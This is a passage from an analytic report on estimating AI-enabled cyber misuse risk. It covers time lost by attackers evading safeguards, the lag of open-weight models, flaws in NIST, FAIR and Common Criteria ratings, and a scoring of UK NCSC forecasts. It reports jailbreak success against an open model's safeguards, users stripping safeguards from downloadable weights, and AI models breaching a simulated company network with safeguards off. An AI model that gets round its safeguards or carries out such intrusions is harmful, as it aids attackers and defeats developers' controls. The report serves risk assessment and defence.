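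Clymer and colleagues also count account bans as time an attacker loses. Red-team members keep their accounts, but the developer tells them when it would have banned them and adds a time penalty. A separate team measures how long it takes to get past the identity checks and open a new account, and experts estimate the time for illegal methods that the team cannot try.

A novice might save some of this time by buying a working method from someone else. Clymer and colleagues' hypothetical developer buys such methods itself whenever their price falls to what a novice could afford, but richer attackers could still buy the more expensive ones. They can also divide the work, so ten people could put in 60 days' effort in six days. A delay measured for novices is therefore a poor guide to how long a criminal group would need, and an estimator should set *E*(*r*) separately for each tier.

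The hypothetical developer also reports the worst cases to the police, but the model assumes that the assistant affects risk only through time. An estimator could add the chance of arrest separately. If each day spent evading safeguards brings a 1 percent chance of arrest, about 55 percent of those who persist for 60 days will remain free, and the 0.2 expected successes fall to 0.11. The risk of arrest might also deter some people from starting, which would reduce *a*.

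Clymer and colleagues call this a toy model with highly uncertain parameters and acknowledge that some of its assumptions are false. The weakest assumption is probably that attempts are independent. If someone publishes a method that works for every request, *E*(*r*) drops sharply for everyone on the same day. When they simulated this, the risk took three months to exceed the developer's limit, because novices still needed time to finish their attempts. That would give the developer time to repair the safeguards or withdraw the assistant. The approach fits harms that take weeks of requests much better than harms that take only a few answers.

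It also assumes that the developer controls the model. When the weights are public, users can remove the safeguards, and nobody can ban those users or withdraw the model. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64 to 100 percent of simulated tests. The same techniques failed against safeguarded Claude models. The researchers work for Anthropic, which competes with GLM's developer, Z.ai, but their result is consistent with AISI's experience that safeguards barely impeded its tests of other recent open models. For downloadable weights, an estimator should usually set *E*(*r*) close to zero.

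### How long an access estimate lasts

Restricting a model delays attackers only until they can download one that is about as good. The most recent estimate of that delay for hacking comes from *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (Lee and Barry, October 2026), by two researchers at Epoch AI, a group that tracks AI progress. GLM-5.3, the best open-weight model on Epoch's index of cyber ability, scored about as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier.

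Other measurements put the lag slightly lower. In July, AISI estimated the cyber lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten through most of 2025. The lag was four or five months on short tasks and about seven on the long simulated attacks. AISI regards the long attacks as weaker evidence because there are fewer of them, but they more closely resemble what a real intruder does, so an estimator shouldn't simply use the shortest lag.

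The lag also depends on when it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) compared models' general ability and found that Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the frontier when its weights came out on November 4. By December 3 no better open model had appeared, and the lag had grown to 93 days. The lag at release is the better guide to how soon attackers will be able to download an equivalent of a new closed model, while the current lag better shows how far their best downloadable model trails the frontier today.

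Project Glasswing shows that an access estimate can go out of date in less than six months. In April 2026, an estimator could have given novices almost no chance of using a model like Mythos Preview. In June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, to the public with safeguards, according to South China Morning Post's *Anthropic opens powerful Mythos AI model to public* (2026). In August, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 but held back its weights for two weeks while it strengthened security, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). By late September the weights were public, and Fasano and colleagues judged that models similar to Mythos Preview had reached malicious actors.

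An annual estimate that begins on the day of a restricted release therefore has to cover the periods before and after an equivalent open model arrives. Suppose that model arrives after six and a half months, and downloadable weights then give skilled groups 2.0 points of uplift instead of 1.0. The tier's expected uplift rises from 0.90 to 1.35, even if no group changes its grade of access. The average over the year is about 1.1, so an estimate based only on the first day's access would be nearly a fifth too low. If the estimate starts four months after the restricted release, only two or three months of the lag remain.

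A cyber access estimate should be revised at least every six months, and sooner if a major open-weight model is released. Less skilled attackers may keep gaining access after the release, because the largest open models need expensive or rented hardware. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card match the best models' performance within a year or less. An attacker then no longer needs to rent a computer from a company that might notice what it is running.

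## Turning ratings into a likelihood

Ratings of skill and access describe an attacker, but the basic equation needs a number of attempts and a chance of success. Security assessors can convert one into the other using a lookup table from NIST, a model called FAIR, or the points system behind Common Criteria, an international standard for certifying security products. All three predate AI models that could help much with hacking. When AI helps attackers, NIST's ratings often don't change, FAIR's results may not reflect an improvement that all attackers share, and a Common Criteria rating can fall sharply without indicating how many attacks to expect.

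### NIST's likelihood table

NIST's *Guide for Conducting Risk Assessments* estimates likelihood in three steps. The assessor first rates how likely an attacker is to start a particular attack within a set period, such as the next year, based on the attacker's intent, capability and targeting. The assessor then rates how likely the attack is to do harm once it has started, based on the attacker's capability and how serious the target's weaknesses are. Finally, the assessor looks up the two ratings in a table to find the overall likelihood, which ranges from Very Low (VL) to Very High (VH).

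| Likelihood that the attack starts | Harm if started: VL | L | M | H | VH |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Very High | L | M | H | VH | VH |
| High | L | M | M | H | VH |
| Moderate | L | L | M | M | H |
| Low | VL | L | L | M | M |
| Very Low | VL | VL | L | L | L |

Suppose a mid-sized company wants to know how likely the hypothetical ransomware group from earlier is to harm it. On NIST's scales, the group's intent is Very High, its capability Moderate and its targeting Low, but NIST gives no formula for combining them. An assessor who stresses intent might rate the likelihood of an attack High. Another might rate it Low because the group has no particular interest in this company. If both rate the chance that an attack would cause harm as Moderate, the first assessor's overall rating will be Moderate and the second's will be Low.

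NIST calls the result a "likelihood score" rather than a likelihood in the strict sense, and the table doesn't follow the rules of probability. The chance that an attack both starts and succeeds can't exceed the chance that it starts, or the chance that it succeeds once started. Yet in 14 of the 25 cells, the overall rating is higher than the lower of its two input ratings. Repeated attempts could justify some of these cells. An attacker who is almost certain to attack may do so many times, and five attempts with a 20 percent chance each give a 67 percent chance of at least one success. But repetition can't justify the cells in the bottom row, where even one attempt is very unlikely. Ratings that are too high may suit a defender, but they would inflate an estimate of expected harm.

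The width of the bands causes more trouble when AI enters the estimate. In the example with the basic equation, AI raised novices' success rate from 0.1 to 0.3 percent and skilled groups' from 5 to 5.5 percent, which added $15 million of harm a year. If NIST's 100-point scale is read as percentages, the novices stay at Very Low and the skilled groups at Low. Both tiers are almost certain to attack someone during the year, so the overall rating is Low for novices and Moderate for skilled groups, with or without AI. A model that tripled an attacker's success rate from 25 to 75 percent would leave the success rating at Moderate, but a rise from 79 to 80 percent would change it to High. An assessor can record the underlying scores next to the ratings, but the table uses only the ratings.

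### FAIR's frequencies and percentiles

Factor Analysis of Information Risk, or FAIR, uses frequencies and probabilities throughout. In the FAIR Institute's *Factor Analysis of Information Risk (FAIR) Model* (2025), risk is the probable frequency and magnitude of future loss. The frequency is a product:

> Losses per year = (contacts per year) × (chance that the attacker acts) × (chance that the attack succeeds)

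A contact puts an attacker in a position to act. For example, a criminal who knows about a company's website and can reach it over the internet is in contact with it. Whether the criminal attacks depends on how valuable the target, how hard the attack and how great the risk of punishment seem. AI can make an attack more likely just by making it look easier. The frequency of contact and the probability that contact leads to an attack together replace the number of actors and attempts in the basic equation, and FAIR's loss magnitude corresponds to harm per success.

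For the chance of success, FAIR compares the attacker's "threat capability" with the target's "resistance strength". Both are percentiles of the attacker population. The Open Group's *Risk Taxonomy (O-RT)*, a FAIR standard from an industry consortium, gives the example of a password rule at the 80th percentile, which means that it should stop the weakest 80 percent of attackers. The chance of success is the probability that capability exceeds resistance:

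> Chance of success = Pr(threat capability > resistance strength)

Analysts rarely know either percentile exactly. In its companion standard on risk analysis, The Open Group has them estimate a minimum, a maximum and a most likely value for each. The range should have a 90 percent chance of containing the true value. To check this, analysts imagine choosing between winning $1,000 if the range contains the true value and winning $1,000 if a wheel with a 90 percent chance of paying out does so. Anyone who prefers the wheel should widen the range. A computer then draws thousands of random pairs of capability and resistance values and counts how often capability is higher.

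A simple case can be worked out by hand. Suppose a company faces 12 attacks a year from a group whose members are spread evenly from the 60th to the 90th percentile, and the company's main control is at the 80th. The third of the group above the 80th percentile gets through, so the company should expect four losses a year. At $200,000 each, they would cost $800,000.

### When every attacker improves

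Suppose a new AI model helps every attacker, so the same control stops only the bottom half. Everyone in the group is above the 50th percentile, so every attack succeeds, and the company should expect 12 losses and $2.4 million of harm. But an analyst who leaves the control at 80 still gets four losses and $800,000, and therefore calculates that the model's marginal risk is zero.

A percentile is a rank, so the group's percentiles don't change. Suppose strength had a unit, attackers ranged evenly from 0 to 100, and the control stopped everyone below 80. If AI adds 30 to everyone's strength, anyone who started above 50 can now beat the control. The attackers all keep their old ranks, so the control's rating should fall from 80 to 50, even though the control itself hasn't changed.

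The Open Group's standard compares resistance strength to the rating of a rope, which stays the same whatever weight hangs from it. But it acknowledges that security controls have no scale of force as well defined as pounds per square inch. Without such a scale, a control's rating is just the share of attackers it stops, and analysts can easily overlook that this share falls when attackers improve.

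Uneven help causes different errors. The table below shows the same group and control in four situations. In the last two, AI doesn't help the group at all.

| Effect of AI | Group's percentiles | Correct rating of control | True chance of success | Chance if the analyst keeps the control at 80 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60–90 | 80 | 33% | 33% |
| Helps all attackers equally | 60–90 | 50 | 100% | 33% |
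| Moves 30 of every 100 attackers from below the group to above it | 30–60 | 50 | 33% | 0% |
| Doubles the number of attackers by adding beginners at the bottom | 80–95 | 90 | 33% | 100% |

The group is exactly as dangerous as before in both the third and last rows, but its rank changes. In the third row, it falls because weaker attackers have overtaken it. An analyst who updates the group's percentiles but not the control's would conclude that the group can never succeed. In the last row, beginners push the group up the ranking, and the same analyst would conclude that it always succeeds.

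FAIR's definitions are consistent if the analyst measures the attacker and the control against the same current population. That means re-rating both whenever a significant new model comes out, which takes a lot of judgement. The analyst could instead fix the population, for example as attackers without AI in 2022. The control would then stay at 80, but the group in the second row would move to between 90 and 120, which goes past the highest possible percentile, 100.

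Estimating the chance of success directly is usually better than using percentiles. The Open Group allows analysts to do this by dividing successful attacks by attempts, and advises them not to break a factor into parts unless they have better data on the parts. For a new AI model, the record of past attacks will be partly out of date, but a trial of the same task with and without the model gives both success rates without ranking attackers.

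### Common Criteria's points for difficulty

Common Criteria avoids the percentile problem by rating how hard an attack is rather than comparing attackers. An evaluator looks for weaknesses in a product and works out the "attack potential" needed to exploit each one. The standard's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022*, gives points for five factors.

| Factor | Points |
|---|---|
| Time | 0 for up to a day, 1 for a week, 2 for two weeks and 4 for a month; then 7, 10, 13, 15 and 17 for two, three, four, five and six months; 19 for anything longer |
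| Expertise | Layman 0; proficient 3; expert 6; experts in several fields 8 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0; restricted 3; sensitive 7; critical 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0; easy 1; moderate 4; difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0; specialised 4; bespoke 7; several kinds of bespoke 9 |

A total of 0 to 9 means the attack needs only Basic potential. A total of 10 to 13 means it needs Enhanced-Basic, 14 to 19 Moderate, and 20 to 24 High. Anything above 24 is Beyond High.

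The manual mentions an attack worth 21 points but doesn't break down the score. For example, an attack scores 21 if it takes an expert two months, with restricted design information, easy access to the product and specialised equipment. Suppose AI lets someone who is proficient but not expert do it in two weeks.

| Factor | Without AI | AI cuts time and expertise | AI also writes the specialised tools |
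|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Two months: 7 | Two weeks: 2 | Two weeks: 2 |
| Expertise | Expert: 6 | Proficient: 3 | Proficient: 3 |
| Knowledge of the product | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 | Restricted: 3 |
| Window of opportunity | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 | Easy: 1 |
| Equipment | Specialised: 4 | Specialised: 4 | Standard: 0 |
| Total | 21: High | 13: Enhanced-Basic | 9: Basic |

The rating falls two bands, from High to Enhanced-Basic. It can fall one more band because the manual counts longer attack scripts and programs as specialised equipment. If the specialised equipment in this case is software that the model can write, the total drops to 9, which is Basic.

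A product could lose its certificate because of this change. *Enhancing Vulnerability Management in Cybersecurity Certification* (Malacario, Persia and Di Pietro, 2026) explains that evaluators accept a weakness as "residual" if exploiting it takes a higher attack potential than the product has to resist. A product that has to resist Moderate attackers can therefore pass with a known weakness that takes High potential to exploit. If AI lowers that requirement to Enhanced-Basic while the certificate is valid, typically five years, the product should fail its next assessment.

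Some ratings would not change at all. An attack on a security chip might take an expert a month and require critical design secrets, a hundred sample chips and bespoke equipment, for a total of 38 points. Even if AI reduced the points for time and expertise to zero, the total would be 28, which is still Beyond High. In the manual's worked example, an attacker guesses a four-digit code at a terminal that allows at most 60 guesses an hour. Finding the code takes about 42 hours on average. A model couldn't make the terminal accept guesses faster, and the attack already needs so little skill that its rating can't go any lower.

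The points for time miss some of AI's most important effects. Cutting an attack from three months to one lowers the score by six points, but cutting it from two years to seven months doesn't change the score, because both are longer than six months. Nor does cutting it from a day to five minutes. An attacker who needs only five minutes per victim can attack far more victims, so an estimate of harm would have to count this separately. Common Criteria also says its values are "not mathematically proven" and that evaluators may need to adjust them. Adding points assumes that a saving in one factor counts the same whatever the others are, although its manual says expertise or equipment can substitute for time.

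A single total also combines the work of finding a weakness with that of exploiting it. Earlier versions of the standard separated the two, but JIL's *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes*, a guide to rating attacks on hardware, notes that this distinction disappeared with version 3.1. It is worth restoring for misuse estimates. If one expert uses AI to find a flaw and publishes a working tool, everyone else needs only enough time and skill to run it. The number of capable attackers may then depend much more on the exploitation rating than on the total.

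These totals measure the potential an attack requires, not how likely it is. An attack that needs only Basic potential may never happen if nobody gains from it. According to the manual, it is hard to derive the probability of an attack from an attacker's motivation, except at the extremes. Some users have nonetheless converted the bands into scores that look more like likelihoods. *Risk management-based security evaluation model for telemedicine systems* gives Basic a score of 5 and Beyond High a score of 1. On this scale, AI would raise the score in the reworked example from 2 to 4, but this doesn't mean that attacks become twice as likely.

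An estimator can still use the points to decide which tiers of attacker could carry out an attack. If the requirement falls from High to Enhanced-Basic, the estimator adds the tiers that now qualify, then looks for separate evidence of how often those attackers would try and how often they would succeed. The points also show which obstacles remain. In the chip example, design secrets, samples and equipment matter more than any knowledge a model could provide.

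### Why matrices can rank risks wrongly

A second NIST table combines overall likelihood with impact to give a level of risk. Such tables, called risk matrices, are common in business and government. The risk analyst Tony Cox argued in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that they give the same rating to very different risks and sometimes give the larger risk the lower rating. Talbot (2018), who defends matrices, summarizes Cox as also arguing that they can correctly compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (2021) reproduces one of Cox's examples in which the larger risk gets the lower rating, involving two environmental hazards and a US military standard.

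NIST's table can give the larger of two risks the lower rating. Suppose a Moderate impact means a loss of $100,000 to $1 million and a High impact means $1 million to $10 million. An attack with a 20 percent chance of causing a $9 million loss has Low likelihood and High impact, so the table rates its risk Low. An attack with a 25 percent chance of causing a $200,000 loss has Moderate likelihood and Moderate impact, so the table rates its risk Moderate. The expected loss from the first attack is $1.8 million, which is 36 times the $50,000 expected loss from the second.

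Cox showed that risk matrices do worst when frequent harms tend to be small and rare harms large, and that they can then lead to worse decisions than choosing at random. Misuse risks often follow this pattern, with many small frauds by novices and a few very damaging operations by states. A developer that used a matrix to choose which threats to study could easily focus on the wrong tier.

Talbot defends matrices mainly on practical grounds, because they keep a workshop on track, produce results quickly and show complicated information in a small space. Those are advantages when people only need to agree on which scenarios to examine more closely. However, *How People Understand Risk Matrices* describes two online experiments, with 2,699 participants in total, in which matrices did not always present information better than text. When likelihood and impact rose in unequal steps, labels that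 reflected those steps helped people understand the matrix.

NIST has also published guidance on methods other than ratings. *Identifying and Estimating Cybersecurity Risk for Enterprise Risk Management* (Quinn, Ivy and colleagues, 2021) covers ranges with a most likely value, branching diagrams of possible events, and simulation. These techniques solve the problem of wide bands, but their inputs can still be wrong.

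### Factors that rise together

Cox made a different objection in a second 2008 article, *Some Limitations of "Risk = Threat × Vulnerability × Consequence" for Risk Analysis of Terrorist Attacks*. The US Department of Homeland Security and others used this formula to decide which buildings and infrastructure to protect. One of its faults, Cox argued, is that multiplying separate estimates ignores correlations between them. The objection also applies to FAIR, because The Open Group assumes that the model's factors are independent, and to the basic equation if an estimator multiplies overall averages.

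AI can make the number of attempts and the chance of success correlated because it can raise both. Suppose there is an even chance that a criminal group adopts a new model. If it does, it will make 20 attempts a year and succeed in 60 percent of them, for 12 successes. If it doesn't, it will make 10 attempts and succeed in 20 percent, for two successes. The expected number of successes is seven a year. An estimator who multiplies the average number of attempts, 15, by the average success rate, 40 percent, gets six.

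Working out each case before averaging solves this problem. For the same reason, the basic equation multiplies the factors within each tier before adding the results. The estimator can still multiply, but has to identify what makes the factors vary together. With AI, adoption and model access are good places to start.

### Attackers who respond to defences

Correlation is harder to handle when attackers create it on purpose. They may respond to a stronger defence by waiting, choosing another target, bringing more resources or changing their method, which NIST calls "threat shifting". The number of attacks on a target therefore depends partly on how well defended it and other targets are.

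Suppose attackers make 100 attempts a year, split evenly between two companies, and succeed 20 percent of the time at each. One company then halves its attackers' chance of success. If the attempts stay evenly split, successes fall from 20 to 15. But if the attackers all move to the other company, they still succeed 20 times, so the new defence has prevented no harm overall.

This was a central issue in a dispute over the Department of Homeland Security's 2006 assessment of bioterrorism risk. The assessment used an event tree, a branching diagram with a probability on every branch. Some branches represented attackers' decisions, and experts estimated those probabilities too. A committee of the US National Research Council reviewed the assessment in *Department of Homeland Security Bioterrorism Risk Assessment: A Call for Change* (2008) and objected that terrorists are intelligent adversaries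 who observe defences and choose whatever best serves their aims. The committee wanted the probabilities of those choices to come from a model of the attackers' decisions. It also advised against using the assessment to make decisions until the department had corrected its faults.

Barry Ezell and colleagues defended event trees in *Probabilistic Risk Analysis and Terrorism Risk* (2010). A probability on an attacker's decision expresses the analyst's uncertainty about what the attacker will do, not a belief that the attacker chooses at random. An expert who supplies this probability can take into account the attacker's goals and knowledge of the defences. Models of attackers' decisions need information that analysts often lack, such as what the attackers want and believe. Ezell and colleagues concluded that no single method was likely to be enough.

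Their reply is convincing for a near-term forecast that assumes defences stay as they are. An analyst may have good evidence that a group will probably choose one target over another, even if they can't model its reasoning. A decision model can also be too confident. In the example of the two companies, a model that assumed perfectly informed attackers would predict that all of them move to the other company. Some real attackers would stay because they had a grudge against the better-defended company or hadn't noticed that its defences had improved.

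The committee's objection still applies when an estimator compares one defence with another. Probabilities that experts gave for the old defences may be wrong for the new ones, however carefully the experts chose them. The estimator has to ask the experts again, this time about attacks under the new defences. If they expect 30 attempts on the better-defended company and 70 on the other, 17 succeed, and the new defence prevents three successes a year. It would prevent five if the attempts were split evenly, and none if they all moved to the other company.

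A decision about releasing an AI model likewise needs a separate set of likelihoods for each option. Releasing the model openly, restricting it to vetted users and withholding it could each change who attacks, which other models they use and which targets they choose. An estimator who used one set for all three options and changed only the uplift would miss the attackers' response.

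## Judging uplift by intelligence assessment

NIST's tables, FAIR and Common Criteria all require a judgement of how much AI helps an attacker. The quickest source is usually an intelligence agency. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ, has made the clearest official attempt to describe that help for each tier of attacker. Since January 2024, it has mostly been right about the kind of help AI gives, but it underestimated how soon advanced help would exist outside the most capable states. Its judgements also don't quantify the uplift.

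### From evidence to a phrase

NCSC analysts combine classified intelligence, industry knowledge, academic work and public information, according to the agency's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat* (2024). Each kind of source covers gaps in the others. For example, a security company sees attacks on its customers but not what a foreign state is preparing. An intercepted message might reveal that plan, though not whether it would work.

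The analysts then use a fixed set of phrases to say how likely each judgement is to be true. The Professional Head of Intelligence Assessment, who sets standards for analysts across the UK government, assigns each phrase a range of probabilities on a scale called the probability yardstick.

| Phrase | Probability |
|---|---|
| Remote chance | 0–5% |
| Highly unlikely | 10–20% |
| Unlikely | 25–35% |
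| Realistic possibility | 40–50% |
| Likely or probable | 55–75% |
| Highly likely | 80–90% |
| Almost certain | 95–100% |

Without the definitions, readers might misread the phrases. A "realistic possibility" can sound like a slim chance, but on the yardstick it is only slightly less likely than not. An "unlikely" event should happen about three times in ten. The ranges also have gaps, so an analyst who thinks the chance is 52 percent has to choose the nearest phrase.

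Likelihood is separate from confidence, which describes how good the evidence is and which analysts usually state as low, moderate or high. Two analysts might both put the chance of an attack at 60 percent, one after years of reports from many sources and the other after a single conversation with an informant. The second analyst should have less confidence, and one new report could change their figure a lot. An estimator would put a wider range around the second figure.

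The NCSC's 2024 assessment gives likelihoods but no confidence levels, and its 2025 successor also omits confidence levels. So a reader can't tell whether a given judgement rests on hundreds of incidents or on one secret report.

### The January 2024 table

The NCSC divided attackers into three tiers. The top tier contains highly capable states with plenty of money and skill in both AI and hacking. The middle tier contains other capable states, companies that sell hacking to states, and organised crime groups. The bottom tier contains less-skilled hackers-for-hire, opportunistic criminals, and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause.

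For each tier, the agency graded the uplift it expected over the next two years in five activities: reconnaissance (researching the target), social engineering (tricking people, for instance with phishing emails), making tools such as malware, lateral movement (spreading from one computer to others on the same network) and exfiltration (copying data out). The grades rise from "minimal uplift" through "moderate uplift" and plain "uplift" to "significant uplift". This order is easy to misread because plain "uplift" ranks above "moderate uplift". For the states and companies in the middle tier, the NCSC's text describes the uplift in social engineering and exfiltration as "moderate", but its table grades both as plain "uplift".

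Most of the ratings follow from the idea that AI in 2024 was good with language and large amounts of data but couldn't replace an expert hacker. All three tiers get "uplift" in exfiltration, because AI can quickly pick out the valuable parts of a large collection of data. In social engineering, the upper two tiers get "uplift" and the less-skilled tier gets "significant uplift (from low base)", because AI removes the spelling and translation mistakes that give phishing away. In reconnaissance, the less-skilled tier gets "uplift" and the upper two get "moderate uplift". In lateral movement, the upper two get "minimal uplift" and the less-skilled tier gets "no uplift".

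The ratings for tools are harder to follow. Highly capable states have a "realistic possibility of uplift" because they might own enough malware to train a model on. The middle tier gets "minimal uplift", but the less-skilled tier gets "moderate uplift (from low base)". Yet in the text, the NCSC predicts that any uplift in developing malware and exploits will be limited, and highly likely restricted to attackers who are already capable. Both can be true if less-skilled attackers get their AI-enabled tools from criminal groups, which the NCSC also expects. In that case, the uplift for less-skilled attackers depends on what criminals sell as well as on which models these attackers can use.

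The "no uplift" rating is the most useful for estimating risk because it identifies lateral movement as a likely bottleneck for less-skilled attackers, however good their phishing becomes. This fits the NCSC's expectation that these attackers would mainly break into more devices and accounts. Those break-ins could still lead to serious attacks, since ransomware groups need initial access to their victims.

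### What could have proved the table wrong

The grades are ranked but have no units, so "significant uplift" could mean twice as many successes or ten times as many. The table also gives no baseline, apart from the words "from low base" in two cells. Without a baseline, even the ranking is ambiguous, because the tier with the larger relative uplift can have the smaller absolute uplift.

The NCSC also used a single grade to cover several kinds of improvement. It expected AI to make reconnaissance and social engineering more effective, more efficient and harder to detect. A high grade could therefore mean more attempts, a better chance of success or both.

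Some observations could still have contradicted the ratings:

| Activity | Evidence against the ratings |
|---|---|
| Reconnaissance | Leading states or organised criminals gain more from AI than novices do, or novices gain nothing |
| Social engineering | Skilled attackers' phishing improves more than novices' |
| Tools | Organised criminals gain more than novices; for leading states, almost nothing would count |
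| Lateral movement | Novices with AI cross networks that similar novices without it cannot |
| Exfiltration | One tier gains clearly more than the others, or AI doesn't help attackers find valuable data |

Ten of the 15 cells are graded "moderate uplift" or higher, and almost any improvement would be consistent with those grades. Comparing tiers is a stricter test, but the tester would first have to choose between relative and absolute uplift. The "no uplift" rating for novices in lateral movement is the easiest to refute, because one good trial could do it. The rating for leading states' tools is the hardest to refute, because it gives a likelihood rather than a size, as the other cells do, and a probability of 40 to 50 percent is compatible with either outcome. The evidence would probably also be secret.

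The whole assessment also assumed no significant breakthrough in "transformative AI", which the NCSC defined as advanced AI with a transformative impact on society. The agency sensibly advised keeping this assumption under review but didn't say what would count as a breakthrough, so anyone defending a failed rating could argue that one had occurred. A specific trigger would have helped, such as a public model completing an attack on a simulated company network by itself. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026) reports that no publicly released model finished AISI's earlier network test before April 2026. By that standard, the assumption held for the full two years and failed about three months after that.

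### How the judgements changed

The NCSC's next assessment, *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, came out in May 2025. The minister who launched it described it as a declassified intelligence assessment, according to Tech Monitor. It has no table of tiers. The agency had expected in 2024 that AI would help attackers primarily with social engineering, but in 2025 it judged that the most significant development was highly likely to come from finding and exploiting software flaws.

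The NCSC still expected a large gap between tiers. In the near term, only highly capable states with enough money, training data and expertise could use AI's full potential in advanced operations. Most other groups were almost certain to use or adapt commercial and open-source models. The agency judged fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks "unlikely to 2027". It also warned that "technical surprise is likely", which on the yardstick means a chance of at least 55 percent. That warning is a reason to doubt the two judgements that depended on AI's limits, but it doesn't show which would fail first.

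The warnings became more urgent in 2026. In June, Britain and its partners in the Five Eyes intelligence alliance (Australia, Canada, New Zealand and the United States) wrote in a joint statement about AI and cyberattacks that "the timeline is not years, it is months" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*). In November, Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) judged in its annual review that AI was unlikely to change attackers' goals fundamentally but highly likely to increase their speed, scale and efficiency, according to the NCSC's *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026). In the basic equation, that mostly means more attempts by the same kinds of people.

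On December 1, 2026, the NCSC published a blog post, *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response*. Two AI models had just broken into a simulated company network that had no planted route in, and the agency told organisations to reassess their risk. According to KBY Technologies, the agency also said in the post that open-weight models will likely reach comparable ability during 2027, and that any cyber risk analysis from 2025 or earlier is likely out of date. By that standard, the agency's own assessments from 2024 and 2025 are probably out of date too.

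### Scoring the forecasts

| Judgement | Stated likelihood | Result by early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024: AI will increase the volume and impact of attacks within two years | Almost certain | Impossible to score |
| 2024: AI will help mainly with social engineering | None | Overtaken |
| 2025: AI will improve existing methods rather than create new kinds of attack | Highly likely | Held so far |
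| 2025: most groups below the leading states will rely on commercial or open models | Almost certain | Held so far |
| 2025: the most significant development will come from finding and exploiting flaws | Highly likely | Held so far |
| 2025: only highly capable states will use AI's full potential in the near term | None | Reasoning overtaken, wording impossible to score |
| 2025: fully automated advanced attacks will not arrive by 2027 | Their development is "unlikely" | Overtaken in simulation, open for real attacks |
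| 2026: attackers will use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028 | Highly likely | Open |

The agency's later reports support the judgement about existing methods. According to HSToday, the agency's 2025 annual review found attackers using AI to enhance their existing tactics. In November 2026, the agency reported "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). None of the weaknesses involved were new, and the attackers were using cheap open models or illegally resold access, much as the agency had predicted in 2025.

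The forecast about volume and impact is hard to check because it is about what AI would cause. Attacks might have increased between January 2024 and January 2026 without AI, and incident counts don't separate out AI's share. The rise reported in November 2026 doesn't show whether the forecast was right either, because it began after the forecast period ended.

The judgement about leading states failed because AI companies built general-purpose models that could hack. Weaker attackers therefore did not need the data and expertise to build good hacking models themselves, which the agency had thought they would lack. One of the two models in the December test cost a median of only $168 per successful attack, according to KBY Technologies. In 2024 the NCSC had allowed for a realistic possibility that data and expertise would matter less as better models spread, and this caveat proved more accurate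 than the main judgement. Even so, the testers had switched off the models' safeguards, which most criminals cannot do with a closed model. A leading state might also still get more out of AI than anyone else. Since nobody has defined AI's "full potential", almost no evidence could disprove the judgement if it is read literally.

The same test is only partial evidence about the automation forecast, because no security team was defending the network. A real automated attack next week wouldn't prove the forecast wrong either, since "unlikely" means a 25 to 35 percent chance. Only a long record can show whether a forecaster's probabilities are sound. If they are, about 16 to 18 of every 20 events an agency calls "highly likely" should happen. Far too few public AI judgements name a clear event and a date to allow this check.

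The ransomware forecast comes closest to being scorable because it specifies a kind of attack, a kind of victim and a date. The agency would still have to say whether "AI-powered" covers malware written by AI or only malware that uses a model while running, and whether "by 2028" includes 2028.

Models improved faster than the agency expected, but attackers were slower to use them than its warnings might have suggested. Martin reports that on November 3, more than four months after the Five Eyes statement, experts had not yet seen exploitation rise to match the surge in newly discovered flaws. Three weeks later the agency announced the marked rise. An estimator should therefore forecast attackers' adoption of AI separately from what the models can do.

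### The case for judgement in words

Intelligence agencies can learn things that no experiment would reveal. Constantin (2026), in *NCSC annual review*, reports the agency's judgement that China is the state best placed to use AI against critical infrastructure and highly likely has the intent to do so. Trials and model tests can measure capability but not intent. But outsiders can't check secret evidence, and an agency whose job includes persuading companies to improve their security may prefer giving an unnecessary warning to failing to predict an attack.

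Assessments are also quick, which matters because the models available to attackers change so often. The agency reported the autumn's attacks within about three months of the start of the rise, while a trial with human participants can take that long to organise and run.

The third advantage is that describing uplift in words avoids false precision. If the NCSC had announced in January 2024 that AI would make novices 2.3 times as good at phishing, the figure would have implied knowledge that nobody had. But anyone calculating expected harm must then turn "significant uplift" into a number, and will probably know less about attackers than the NCSC does.

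The agency already uses the yardstick to attach ranges to its phrases for likelihood, and it could do the same for its grades of uplift. "Moderate uplift" might mean 1.2 to 2 times as many successes for a given tier and activity, and "significant uplift" more than five times as many. Such ranges would still express uncertainty, but a trial could contradict them. The agency's December 2026 post is less precise than even the yardstick allows. KBY Technologies reports that the agency called it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could compromise "a proportion" of UK company networks. "Possible" is not one of the yardstick's phrases, and "a proportion" could mean 1 percent or 50 percent.

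An estimator can use the current grades to decide which tiers and which attack steps to measure first, but needs other evidence to estimate the size of the uplift.

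## Measuring uplift in trials with people

A trial can turn a grade such as "significant uplift" into a number. Researchers recruit people who stand in for a tier of attackers and give a random half of them an AI model. The other half, the control group, usually have the internet but no AI. Everyone attempts the same task, and the researchers compare how many people in each group finish and how quickly. Because the split is random, the two groups should be about equally skilled, and a large difference in results probably comes from the model. The two completion rates give both the absolute and the relative uplift.

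Trials of AI uplift are harder to run than most trials. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) adapts standards from medicine, psychology and other fields. It warns that control participants may secretly use a chatbot and that a developer may update the model halfway through the study.

### The first trials

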